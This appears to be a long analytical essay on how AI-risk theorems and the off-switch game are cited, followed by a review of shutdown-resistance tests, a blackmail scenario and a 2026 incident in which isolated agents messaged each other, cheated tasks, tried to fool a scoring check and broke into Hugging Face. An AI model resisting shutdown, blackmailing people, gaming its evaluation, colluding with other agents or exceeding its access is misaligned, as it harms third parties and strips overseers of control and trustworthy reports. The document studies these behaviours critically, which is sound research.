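Critics can overstate the 2021 paper too. Thorstad cites Turner and colleagues, among other sources, for the argument that artificial agents "will be motivated to seek power, thereby disempowering humanity" and causing an existential catastrophe. The 2021 paper doesn't prove that anyone would be disempowered, and it doesn't argue that a catastrophe would occur. Because Thorstad cites several works for one sentence, a reader can't tell which of them supports which part. He describes the theorem much more carefully when he assesses it.

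Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, cites the paper to reject its measure of power, POWER. Oberman models an AI that can only give advice and asks how much power a person loses by coming to rely on it. POWER is unsuitable for this because it depends on a prior, an assumed distribution over reward functions. Oberman calls such a prior "the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems".

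That criticism is right about POWER, and about anyone who uses the theorems to predict what an AI will do. It applies less well to the 2021 theorem itself, which holds for every orbit and doesn't assume that one orbit is likelier than another. The theorem does, however, count the members within each orbit equally.

Oberman's alternative starts with an ordering that uses no prior. In this ordering, one state has at least as much power as another only if it is at least as good for every possible utility function. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor one who can travel. It also can't rank the lower right state above shutdown in the 2021 paper's eight-state example, because an agent rewarded only for shutdown would do better in shutdown. So an ordering with no prior at all can't settle the comparison for which people usually cite the theorem.

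| Citing sentence | What it keeps | What it loses or adds | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and Tadepalli, 2022 abstract | Optimal policies, most reward functions, full observability | Loses the symmetries and average reward | Condition omitted |
| Turner, dissertation | Most reward functions | Loses the symmetries and optimal policies | Condition omitted |
| Ngo and colleagues | Optimal policies, random reward functions, tendency, a class of environments | Nothing that changes the claim | Accurate |
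| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Optimality, tendency, a wide range of objectives | Loses the symmetries | Condition omitted |
| *Institutional AI* | Symmetries, optimal policies, tendency | Nothing that changes the claim | Accurate |
| *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* | MDPs, optimal policies | Loses the symmetries, tendency and most reward functions | Condition omitted |
| *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* | MDPs, structural conditions, optimal policies, tendency | Nothing that changes the claim | Accurate |
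| *SysAdmin* | "Suggests" | Adds "will naturally" and "any goal", and replaces optimal with capable | Stronger than the theorem |
| Thorstad, on the catastrophe argument | A wide variety of goals | Adds the disempowerment of humanity | Stronger than the theorem |
| *The Veto Variable*, on the 2021 theorem | Symmetries, optimal policies, most reward functions | Nothing that changes the claim | Accurate |
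| *The Veto Variable*, on the 2022 theorem | Retargetability by name, tendency | Loses the requirement that behaviour follow the objective | Condition omitted |

Six of these sentences misreport the 2021 theorem. All six leave out the symmetries, though three keep the optimality condition. This fits Ofer's worry about the title fairly well, but four other citations are accurate.

Strong verbs are a poor guide to overstatement. Ngo and colleagues write that Turner and colleagues "prove" their result, and *The Veto Variable* also uses "proved". Both sentences are accurate because the verb is followed by the theorem itself. *SysAdmin* uses the milder "suggests" but follows it with a claim that nobody has proved.

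### How resources get in

A paper can cite the theorem accurately and still leave readers thinking that it covers acquiring resources, usually because of how the paper defines power-seeking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines it as the tendency "to preserve options and acquire resources", whatever the goals, and then cites the theorems for the claim that power-seeking tends to be optimal. Under that definition, the claim means that acquiring resources tends to be optimal, which Turner and colleagues only conjectured. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* also includes acquiring resources in its definition, just before its careful summary of the theorem.

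The 2021 paper makes this mistake easy. Its abstract begins with some researchers' speculation that agents would seek "resources and power", then describes proofs about power. Turner and colleagues also explain power with the saying "money is power". Someone who reads only the first page will miss the more guarded wording in the conclusion, that seeking control will often involve resisting shutdown "and perhaps monopolizing resources".

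*The AI Risk Spectrum* also cites an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. This is evidence that trained agents will take useful objects, but it comes from one game in which blocks help, so it can't show that resources are useful for most goals. Anyone who needs a theorem about resources would do better to cite Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model includes them, and to report what that model assumes about the agent's preferences.

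### Following citations back

Many papers cite a survey instead of the theorem. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that advanced AI systems might accumulate power and resources, "such as financial assets", and cites Ngo and colleagues, who list acquiring resources, for example by earning money, among the subgoals that help with many final goals. They cite Bostrom before this list and Turner and colleagues after it.

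For the claim about money, these papers offer the 2021 conjecture about resources but no proof. The lack of proof does little harm here, because *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* presents the claim only as something systems "might" do, and both the conjecture and Bostrom's informal argument about resources support that.

A paper can also state a claim more confidently than its source does. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) asks why the evidence for power-seeking is weak if the theoretical arguments are strong, and suggests as "one plausible explanation" that current models aren't yet capable or goal-directed enough. *Institutional AI*, apparently summarising this review, reports that clear examples are absent "likely because" systems aren't sophisticated enough, and not because the theory is wrong. This turns a possible explanation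 into the probable one and rules out the alternative without any new evidence.

A longer chain of citations starts with *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that misaligned systems could pursue power and undermine human control. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues in ordinary prose for the hypothesis that "suitably strategic and intelligent agents", if they plan in suitable ways, will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power. A footnote cites a 2019 draft of the power-seeking paper, where the chain ends, as "a formal version of a similar argument". Carlsmith's wording is modest, since a similar argument needn't have the same conclusion.

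Turner and Tadepalli cite Carlsmith in turn, writing that they don't motivate the risks from power-seeking AI and referring readers to him for that. Both citations are reasonable, since Carlsmith wanted a formal counterpart to his argument and Turner and Tadepalli wanted an account of why their theorem might matter. But a reader who finds the two works separately could easily count them as independent support for the same conclusion. Carlsmith's footnote doesn't show that the strategic agents he describes behave like the optimal policies in the theorem, and Turner and Tadepalli leave the case for real-world danger to him.

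## Russell's coffee robot and the off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, explained why a machine might resist shutdown with the line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He meant this as a criticism of one way of building machines, and he proposed another under which a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone, but the line is easy to quote without the proposal.

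### The line and the argument behind it

Papers cite different sources for the line. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits it to an article that Russell, one of the paper's four authors, had published that June. But that article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* in Scientific American, describes the coffee robot without using the line. It says that a machine "cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead". Russell used the exact words in his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, and told the audience to repeat them three times a day. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

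In the talk, someone tells a robot to fetch the coffee. The robot works out how it might fail, notices that someone might switch it off, and disables the switch. It then tasers the other customers in Starbucks in case they interfere. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it values staying on only as a means to its goal.

As with the chess robot, a strong enough penalty for tampering with the switch would change the coffee robot's choice, so the argument depends on the robot caring only about its task. Russell stated this condition explicitly in a 2019 exchange quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, describing a toy Markov decision process in which the agent's "only reward comes from fetching the coffee".

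The robot must also be certain of its objective. It takes "fetch the coffee" as the complete and final statement of what matters, so it treats a person reaching for the switch as an obstacle rather than a sign that it has misunderstood. Russell told the TED audience that the failure "follows from having a concrete, definite objective", and he has long argued that engineers should stop building machines with such objectives.

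Russell's alternative has three principles. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people choose. Such a robot would reason that a person will switch it off only if it is doing something wrong. It doesn't want to do anything wrong but doesn't know exactly what would be wrong, so it should let the person decide. The 2016 article had already concluded that the robot has "a positive incentive to keep the off switch intact". In lecture slides from 2020, Russell contrasted a machine that disables its switch to get the coffee with one that will "allow self to be switched off".

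### Act, switch off or ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this reasoning into a game with one round and two players. The robot is considering an action and wants whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. She does know, though she can't simply write her preferences into its program. The robot has three options:

- It can act without asking, which gives the human the action's value, good or bad.
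- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, leaving the human to approve it or switch the robot off.

The first option, acting without asking, covers any way of getting round human oversight, including disabling the off switch. In this model, a program that runs a command without checking with its user has taken the same option as a robot that cuts the wire to its switch.

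*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. There is a 60% chance that the booking is good for Alice, and its average value is then 30. If Rob asks, Alice approves the booking if it is good for her and otherwise refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, on average.

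Asking is worth 8 more than booking because Alice refuses the bad bookings, which have a 40% chance of arising and an average value of −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes, so suppose Alice decides wrongly with probability p, whether the booking is good or bad. The good bookings now contribute 18 × (1 − p), since she refuses some of them, and the bad ones she lets through subtract 8p. Asking is therefore worth 18 − 26p. Booking without asking is worth 10, so it is better when Alice is wrong more than about 31% of the time. If she decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth only 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human whose choice is unrelated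 to the action's value to lightning. A robot learns nothing about its mistakes from a lightning strike, so it has no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how likely the human is to decide correctly in each case. The paper's formula gives the 18 − 26p above when Alice is equally reliable in both cases, but it also lets the two kinds of mistake differ. In this model, only mistaken refusals can give Rob a reason to bypass his off switch. If Alice never turns down a good hotel but sometimes approves a bad one, Rob never does better by acting without her. Even if she approves everything, asking is worth 10, the same as booking. If she catches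 every bad hotel but also refuses good ones, Rob does better without her once she refuses more than about 44% of the good ones.

The size of the mistakes matters too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. Suppose Alice tosses a coin whenever the hotel is worth between −10 and +10 to her and otherwise decides correctly. She is wrong 10% of the time, but asking is still worth 17.5. If she were wrong just as often regardless of the stakes, asking would be worth 15.4.

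### What certainty does to the incentive

If Rob is certain that the booking is worth 10 to Alice, he has no incentive to ask her first. If she always decides correctly, she will approve, so both options are worth 10. If she might refuse by mistake, Rob does better to book without asking.

A robot's incentive to ask can shrink even when it isn't completely certain. In Neth's second version of the example, the booking could be worth anything from −10 to +90, so Rob is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel. Asking is then worth 40.5 and booking 40. If Alice makes mistakes with probability p, asking is worth 40.5 − 41p, so Rob does better by booking without asking if she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

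| What Rob believes the booking is worth | Booking without asking | Asking an Alice who is always right | Booking wins if Alice is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anything from −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The coffee robot belongs in the bottom row. It is certain that coffee is good, so if a person might still switch it off, it can only treat that as a mistake to prevent. The game therefore includes Russell's original argument as a special case and also gives the conditions under which the argument fails.

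A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. If Rob has no information about what Alice likes, it has no reason to propose this hotel over any other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They warn that an overconfident robot will be "difficult to correct" and an underconfident one "ineffective".

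A robot that learns from people should also become more certain over time, which gives it less reason to defer. After the TED talk, the host asked Russell what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that it will "only become more certain as it becomes more correct". If so, the loss of deference matters much less, because a robot that stops asking Alice will usually be right about what she wants.

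Learning can fall short of this even when the person never makes a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit for robots that infer a person's goal from her actions. Suppose a robot thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer tea or to have no preference between tea and coffee, in which case she picks at random. If she prefers tea and makes some, the robot's confidence in the right answer rises only from a half to two-thirds, because someone with no preference would also make tea half the time. The robot at least remains unsure, which is less dangerous than becoming confident of something false.

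### A sign error, and other ways for deference to fail

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a robot can be uncertain about human preferences and still ignore an order to shut down. An incorrigible system is one that resists correction, and CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework on which the off-switch game is based. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which value is correct. But one time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

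The faulty robot is uncertain, as Russell recommends, but both values it considers for the risky action are higher than the 1 it would get for the safe action or the 0 for shutting down, so nothing the human does can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is a disaster, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. That is more than the human can gain on average from all the other cases combined. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it.

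Carey found that a robot hard-wired to obey the instruction does better. The human can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the advantage disappears if the robot can find a way to avoid ever receiving the instruction. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers get every relevant assumption right.

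The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in an example about deleting files. A user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant has a piece of code that works properly on only one of them. The user knows the version but not the code, and the assistant knows the code but not the version. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following value in each:

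| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational user and an assistant whose only goal is to help, the best arrangement sometimes has the assistant bypass the off switch.

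The assistant can solve this by telling the user which code it has. The user can then approve the two good combinations and reject the rest, so always asking is worth 2, the maximum possible. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the user. But they also show that limited communication can make the assistant defer less often than it would with no communication at all.

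*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on an AI alignment forum, changes three other assumptions: that the game is played once, that the human is rational and that getting her feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. Small changes to each can produce a robot that doesn't defer. In the hotel example, Rob stops asking a perfectly reliable Alice if interrupting her reduces the payoff by more than 8, or by more than 0.5 in the version where Rob is 90% sure. The post adds that a robot that defers most of the time may still protect people from the most catastrophic outcomes. This fits the example, where Rob gains most from asking when a bad booking would be very bad.

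Neth gives two further reasons why a robot might not defer. First, it might mishear Alice. If communication noise turns some of her approvals into refusals and some of her refusals into approvals, the effect on Rob's calculation is the same as if she had made the mistakes herself, so if Rob is 90% sure, it should stop asking once the error rate passes 1.2%. Second, the robot might not value learning. The proof assumes that it maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly, but an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can have reason to turn down free information, because the information might mislead it. Designers might well want such a cautious agent.

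Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out another limit, which is that the robot in their game can learn about the human's preferences only by letting her decide. Suppose Rob could disable the switch and learn exactly what the hotel is worth to Alice by reading her messages. Rob could then make only the good bookings, which is worth 18, the same as asking an Alice who never makes mistakes. If she ever refuses a good hotel by mistake, Rob does better by reading her messages. People leave a great deal of written evidence about their preferences, which Russell himself counts as a reason for optimism, so this may be the limit most likely to matter in practice.

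### The conclusion, with its conditions

In the off-switch game, a robot's only aim is to do what a person wants, and it is unsure whether some action would serve that aim. It does better by letting her switch it off if it expects her correct refusals to prevent more harm than her mistaken ones lose in benefit. This holds if asking her takes no time or effort, she knows what the robot knows, and it has no other way to learn her preferences. The result is also good for her only if the robot's beliefs about what she might want are roughly right.

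*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first tells the robot something about her preferences. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If she isn't, uncertainty is "a necessary condition" for the robot to leave the switch alone, but it may not be sufficient, as Carey's robot shows.

This conclusion is about one robot whose ultimate aim is part of the model, whereas the shutdown result in the 2021 theorem involves counting possible goals. It doesn't show that any real system resembles that robot. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Tests in which language models resist or accept shutdown therefore don't confirm or refute this conclusion.

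### Two opposite misreadings

In Russell's account, a robot disables its off switch because its objective is fixed. In the off-switch game, an equally intelligent robot that is unsure what the human wants can have good reason to leave the switch alone. Someone could miss this and take the game, or the coffee line, as proof that robots will disable their off switches. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, a LessWrong post about *Human Compatible*, comes close. It opens by explaining that an intelligent machine "understands that it can't complete its objective if switched off", and that the surest way to prevent this is to disable the switch. The post does say that getting the coffee is the machine's only job, but it attributes the behaviour to intelligence rather than to the fixed objective.

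Russell's own wording sometimes invites this reading. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, he wrote that "switching the machine off won't work" because a superintelligent entity will already have taken steps to prevent it. That sentence omits the condition, which appears in the article's first paragraph, where he blames machines built to pursue a fixed objective, and in the last, where he says that engineers must replace them. Quoting only the middle of the article therefore makes Russell appear to predict an outcome he was trying to prevent.

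Wängberg and colleagues are more careful, citing the game for the claim that agents whose goals conflict with human interests "may even resist" being shut down. The game gives this some support, because a robot that is sure of its goal has a reason to bypass a person who might stop it by mistake.

The opposite misreading is that uncertainty solves the shutdown problem. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that AI systems will stay safe because they are unsure what people want and must ask people for guidance. This leaves out the requirement that the human be reliable enough and the robot's beliefs sound enough. It may still be a fair report of Russell, who has made equally strong statements. Russell (2019) wrote in the New York Times that machines of the new kind "will allow themselves to be switched off", although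 he added that putting the model into practice would take a lot of research.

A more technical summary has the same gap. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) says that a robot which is uncertain about human preferences "has a nonnegative incentive to allow itself to be switched off", and that in general it will defer. The same sentences appear in Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. This is false as a general claim about uncertain robots. If Alice is wrong 40% of the time, Rob is still unsure what she wants, but asking is worth 7.6 and booking is worth 10, so the incentive to ask is −2.4. The original theorem avoids this by requiring the human to be rational. Russell discusses human irrationality at length later in the 2022 essay, but as a difficulty for learning what people want, not as an exception to this result.

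Russell also didn't want robots to defer in every case. When the TED host suggested a built-in rule that a robot should always comply if a human tries to switch it off, Russell answered, "Absolutely not", and gave the example of a self-driving car with a five-year-old inside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use almost the same example, saying it would be irresponsible for a car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child "a big red off switch". Under their model, a robot should ignore the toddler, but it would also ignore its adult owner if it mistook the owner for a toddler. A designer who needs a switch that works every time therefore can't rely on the robot's own calculation.

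A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* wrote that "where there's a proof there's also an assumption". A summary can include the assumption without getting much longer. For example, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, accurately reports Carey's result in one sentence, which says that incorrigibility "may still arise" if the system's uncertainty about the reward function "is not appropriately specified".

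## Self-preservation reported as a survival instinct

In Stuart Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee disables its off switch only so that it can get the coffee. In 2025, researchers observed something comparable when some language models got round a shutdown script and went on answering maths questions. News outlets reported that AI might be developing a "survival drive", which most readers take to mean that a model wants to live. That would make survival a final goal, whereas instrumental convergence is about survival as a means to other goals, and it could be true of a model that had no interest in survival itself.

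### Five explanations for one behaviour

A model could block its own shutdown for any of at least five reasons, and its actions might look the same in every case. To tell the reasons apart, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes.

| Explanation | How it would produce the behaviour | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| A means to the task | The model works out that it can't finish if it is off | It stops resisting once the task is done, or when shutdown would help the task |
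| A trained disposition | Training rewarded getting past obstacles, and the habit carries over | The behaviour becomes more common during training and appears even where it gains the model nothing |
| Imitation | The training text contains machines that fight being switched off, and the model plays the part | The rate depends on how story-like the scene is, or on which character the model is playing |
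| Conflicting instructions | The model has orders both to finish and to allow shutdown, and puts the wrong one first | It complies once someone explains which order comes first |
| A valued end | The model wants to keep running for its own sake | It resists after the task is over and against clear orders, and sacrifices the task to keep running |

A model that keeps itself running is an example of instrumental convergence only if it does so as a means to its task. Even then it is a single example, and the thesis is that agents with a wide range of goals would do the same.

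Explanations for a model's resistance to shutdown can overlap. Suppose a user tells a model to finish ten sums and also to allow a shutdown after the fifth. The model may resist the shutdown because it reasons that it can't finish the sums once it is off, and it may reason that way because training rewarded finished work. Conflicting instructions, instrumental reasoning and a trained disposition would then all help explain the resistance.

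Telling a habit apart from fresh reasoning usually requires data from training as well as from tests. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, a question people had mostly debated qualitatively.

### Palisade's shutdown test

Most of the "survival drive" headlines came from one experiment by Palisade Research, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and a model ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted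 in 88% to 95% of runs.

Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the user told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when the user added that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

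Conflicting instructions are a good explanation of these figures for GPT-5 and o3, and a weaker one for Grok 4, because it kept resisting in two-thirds of runs after the user had explained which instruction should yield. But a model that valued its survival above all else would be unlikely to give it up in 98% of runs because of a more emphatic sentence.

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. He doubts that Palisade's test is much evidence about a system whose continued operation would cause a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, it was one task in one study, and most of the resistance came from one model. He adds that most of the results for the other twelve models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems generous, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten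 when no instruction forbade it.

### Clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit all its answers at the end to complete the task. With the third problem, it learned that asking for the next one would shut it down, so obeying meant failing the task. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes with each set of instructions and counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately.

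| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning of deletion and replacement by a newer model | 100% |
| No advance word, but the shutdown request comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

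The 93% non-compliance rate in the first row can't be compared with Palisade's figures because it includes mild evasions, such as submitting the answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 episodes of each test that used the instructions in the last three rows.

The last row is the best evidence against a survival drive, because a drive to keep running for its own sake would presumably be as strong after the maths as during it. The model's written reasoning is also evidence against one. Whenever the model failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress.

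The model also often remarked that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. An AI classifier found such remarks in about 310 (33%) of the non-compliant episodes without an advance warning and about 140 (89%) of those with one. If a model treats the shutdown threat as part of a puzzle, its behavior isn't good evidence of what it would do if the threat were real.

The deletion warning is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers added it only to instructions that already put shutdown first. The test would have missed a mild wish to survive that a clear order overrides, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't rule one out. They also don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. A model that disobeyed 0.3% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure.

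Google DeepMind's researchers also tested Palisade's clarified instructions in their environment and found them less effective than their own. They conclude that models are very sensitive to wording, which is a real danger when a model acts on its own. But they see this more as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, than as evidence that a model has its own agenda. Still, "ambiguity" understates some of the behavior. With the instructions in the second row, which required Gemini to comply, it did something else first in 16% of episodes, sometimes including attempts to disable the shutdown script.

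Readers of the post disagreed about whether any of this was instrumental convergence. One commenter thought it plainly was, because the model recognises that preventing shutdown would help with its goal, even though that reason isn't strong enough to override an explicit order. Clearer orders can suppress the bad behaviours someone has thought of, but nobody can list every bad behaviour in a prompt.

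One of the researchers replied by distinguishing "narrow" from "general" instrumental convergence. A model shows the narrow kind when it resists shutdown because shutdown would stop its current task, and the general kind when reinforcement learning has left it inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The researcher thought narrow reasoning and instruction-following explained all the results. The commenter answered that the thesis describes exactly this narrow reasoning, and that the behaviour would spread if a model simply applied it to more tasks.

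The commenter is right about the concept, because Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on an inborn urge to survive. The researcher has the better case about the evidence. One maths task can show that a model sometimes reasons this way, but it can't show that the model would do so across a wide range of goals, let alone that training is strengthening the tendency.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's best-known test, published as *Agentic Misalignment*, attracted attention when the company released Claude 4. As Thorstad describes it, the model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

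Thorstad takes this as a sign that some leading systems may already resist shutdown in some situations. The reason can't be determined from the scenario alone. The model may have been imitating fiction, which is more plausible here than in a maths test because the deadline, guilty secret and threatened machine resemble the plot of a thriller. Other possible explanations are that the model needed to stay on for some task or that it valued staying on.

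Telling these explanations apart requires testing variants of the scene. If the model still blackmails someone when a replacement would do its work equally well, the blackmail is probably not a way of protecting that work. If the blackmail stops when the same facts appear in a dull maintenance log, the dramatic presentation was probably part of the cause.

### How a means became an instinct

When Palisade published an update in October 2025, it said on X that the lack of "robust explanations" for shutdown resistance was "not ideal". One of its researchers later agreed with Google DeepMind that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and said the team had never attributed it to a general survival motive.

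Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* nevertheless said the company had claimed that chatbots may be developing their own "survival drive". But Live Science did ask under the headline whether it was "all in how they prioritize tasks", which is close to what the experiments suggest.

Other outlets dropped the hedge in different places. ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* (2025) has no hedge in its headline, though its opening sentence has "could be developing". The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* keeps "may" in the headline, but the article begins by reporting that certain models "are learning to fight for their survival". Palisade compared different models and instructions, but it didn't follow a model over time to see whether it was learning to do this.

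Slashdot's *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say* (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who told the Guardian that he would expect models to have a "survival drive" unless their makers had worked hard to prevent one. He explained that surviving is "an important instrumental step" towards many goals. Adler was using the phrase much as Omohundro used "drive", for a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it. Repeating the phrase without his explanation makes survival sound like an instinct rather than a means to other goals.

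Amanda Gefter's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how a similar story spread. In autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the hosts of the talk show *Morning Joe* that OpenAI had set GPT-4 to solve captchas, the visual puzzles websites use to keep out bots. In his account, GPT-4 couldn't solve them, so it went to a site where people hire others for odd jobs and asked a worker to do it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. One of the hosts called the example "terrifying".

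Harari repeated the story in the New York Times and on *The Daily Show*, where the audience gasped. Gefter calls it "wildly misleading" and cites transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment. Whether the model showed initiative depends on what the researchers supplied and suggested beforehand, but in Harari's version they only set a test. Retellings of the survival stories omit the same sort of detail. A reader who hears that o3 sabotaged its own shutdown, but not that it had been told to finish some maths, is left to supply a motive.

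### The Hugging Face incident

A much more serious case arose in July 2026, during a test that was not designed to study self-preservation. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

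About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its servers and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), obtained a limited amount of private data. (Words such as "wanted" and "believed" describe the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked.)

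The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from this group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it and treated Hugging Face as a possible source of clues to how it worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

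Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly, and it labeled 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels closely. Staying in operation was not among the seven motives listed.

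The interest in credentials and infrastructure comes closest to what Bostrom described. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be "instrumentally useful to the collective", such as access and information. So agents with different tasks were seeking the same intermediate goals. But their final goals varied little, because all of these agents were trying to pass the same kind of test.

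The evidence for self-preservation was weaker. The agents' research often relied on volunteers, who risked ending their runs or failing their tasks. One agent agreed to an experiment after another asked it to accept "permadeath". A second had plenty of computing budget left but reasoned that its prospects were already "near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore "rational". Another agent called off an experiment because the risk to its own task seemed to outweigh the benefit.

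Agents would behave this way if they valued a run for what it could still achieve. This behavior counts against the idea that they valued continuing to run for its own sake, but not decisively, because ending a run doesn't delete the model. An agent could care about the model's survival and still give up its own run.

Pursuing the task doesn't explain everything the agents did, since many helped others to their own disadvantage. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to work together. It found that this communication and complex forms of cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model involved, as one would expect of a trained disposition.

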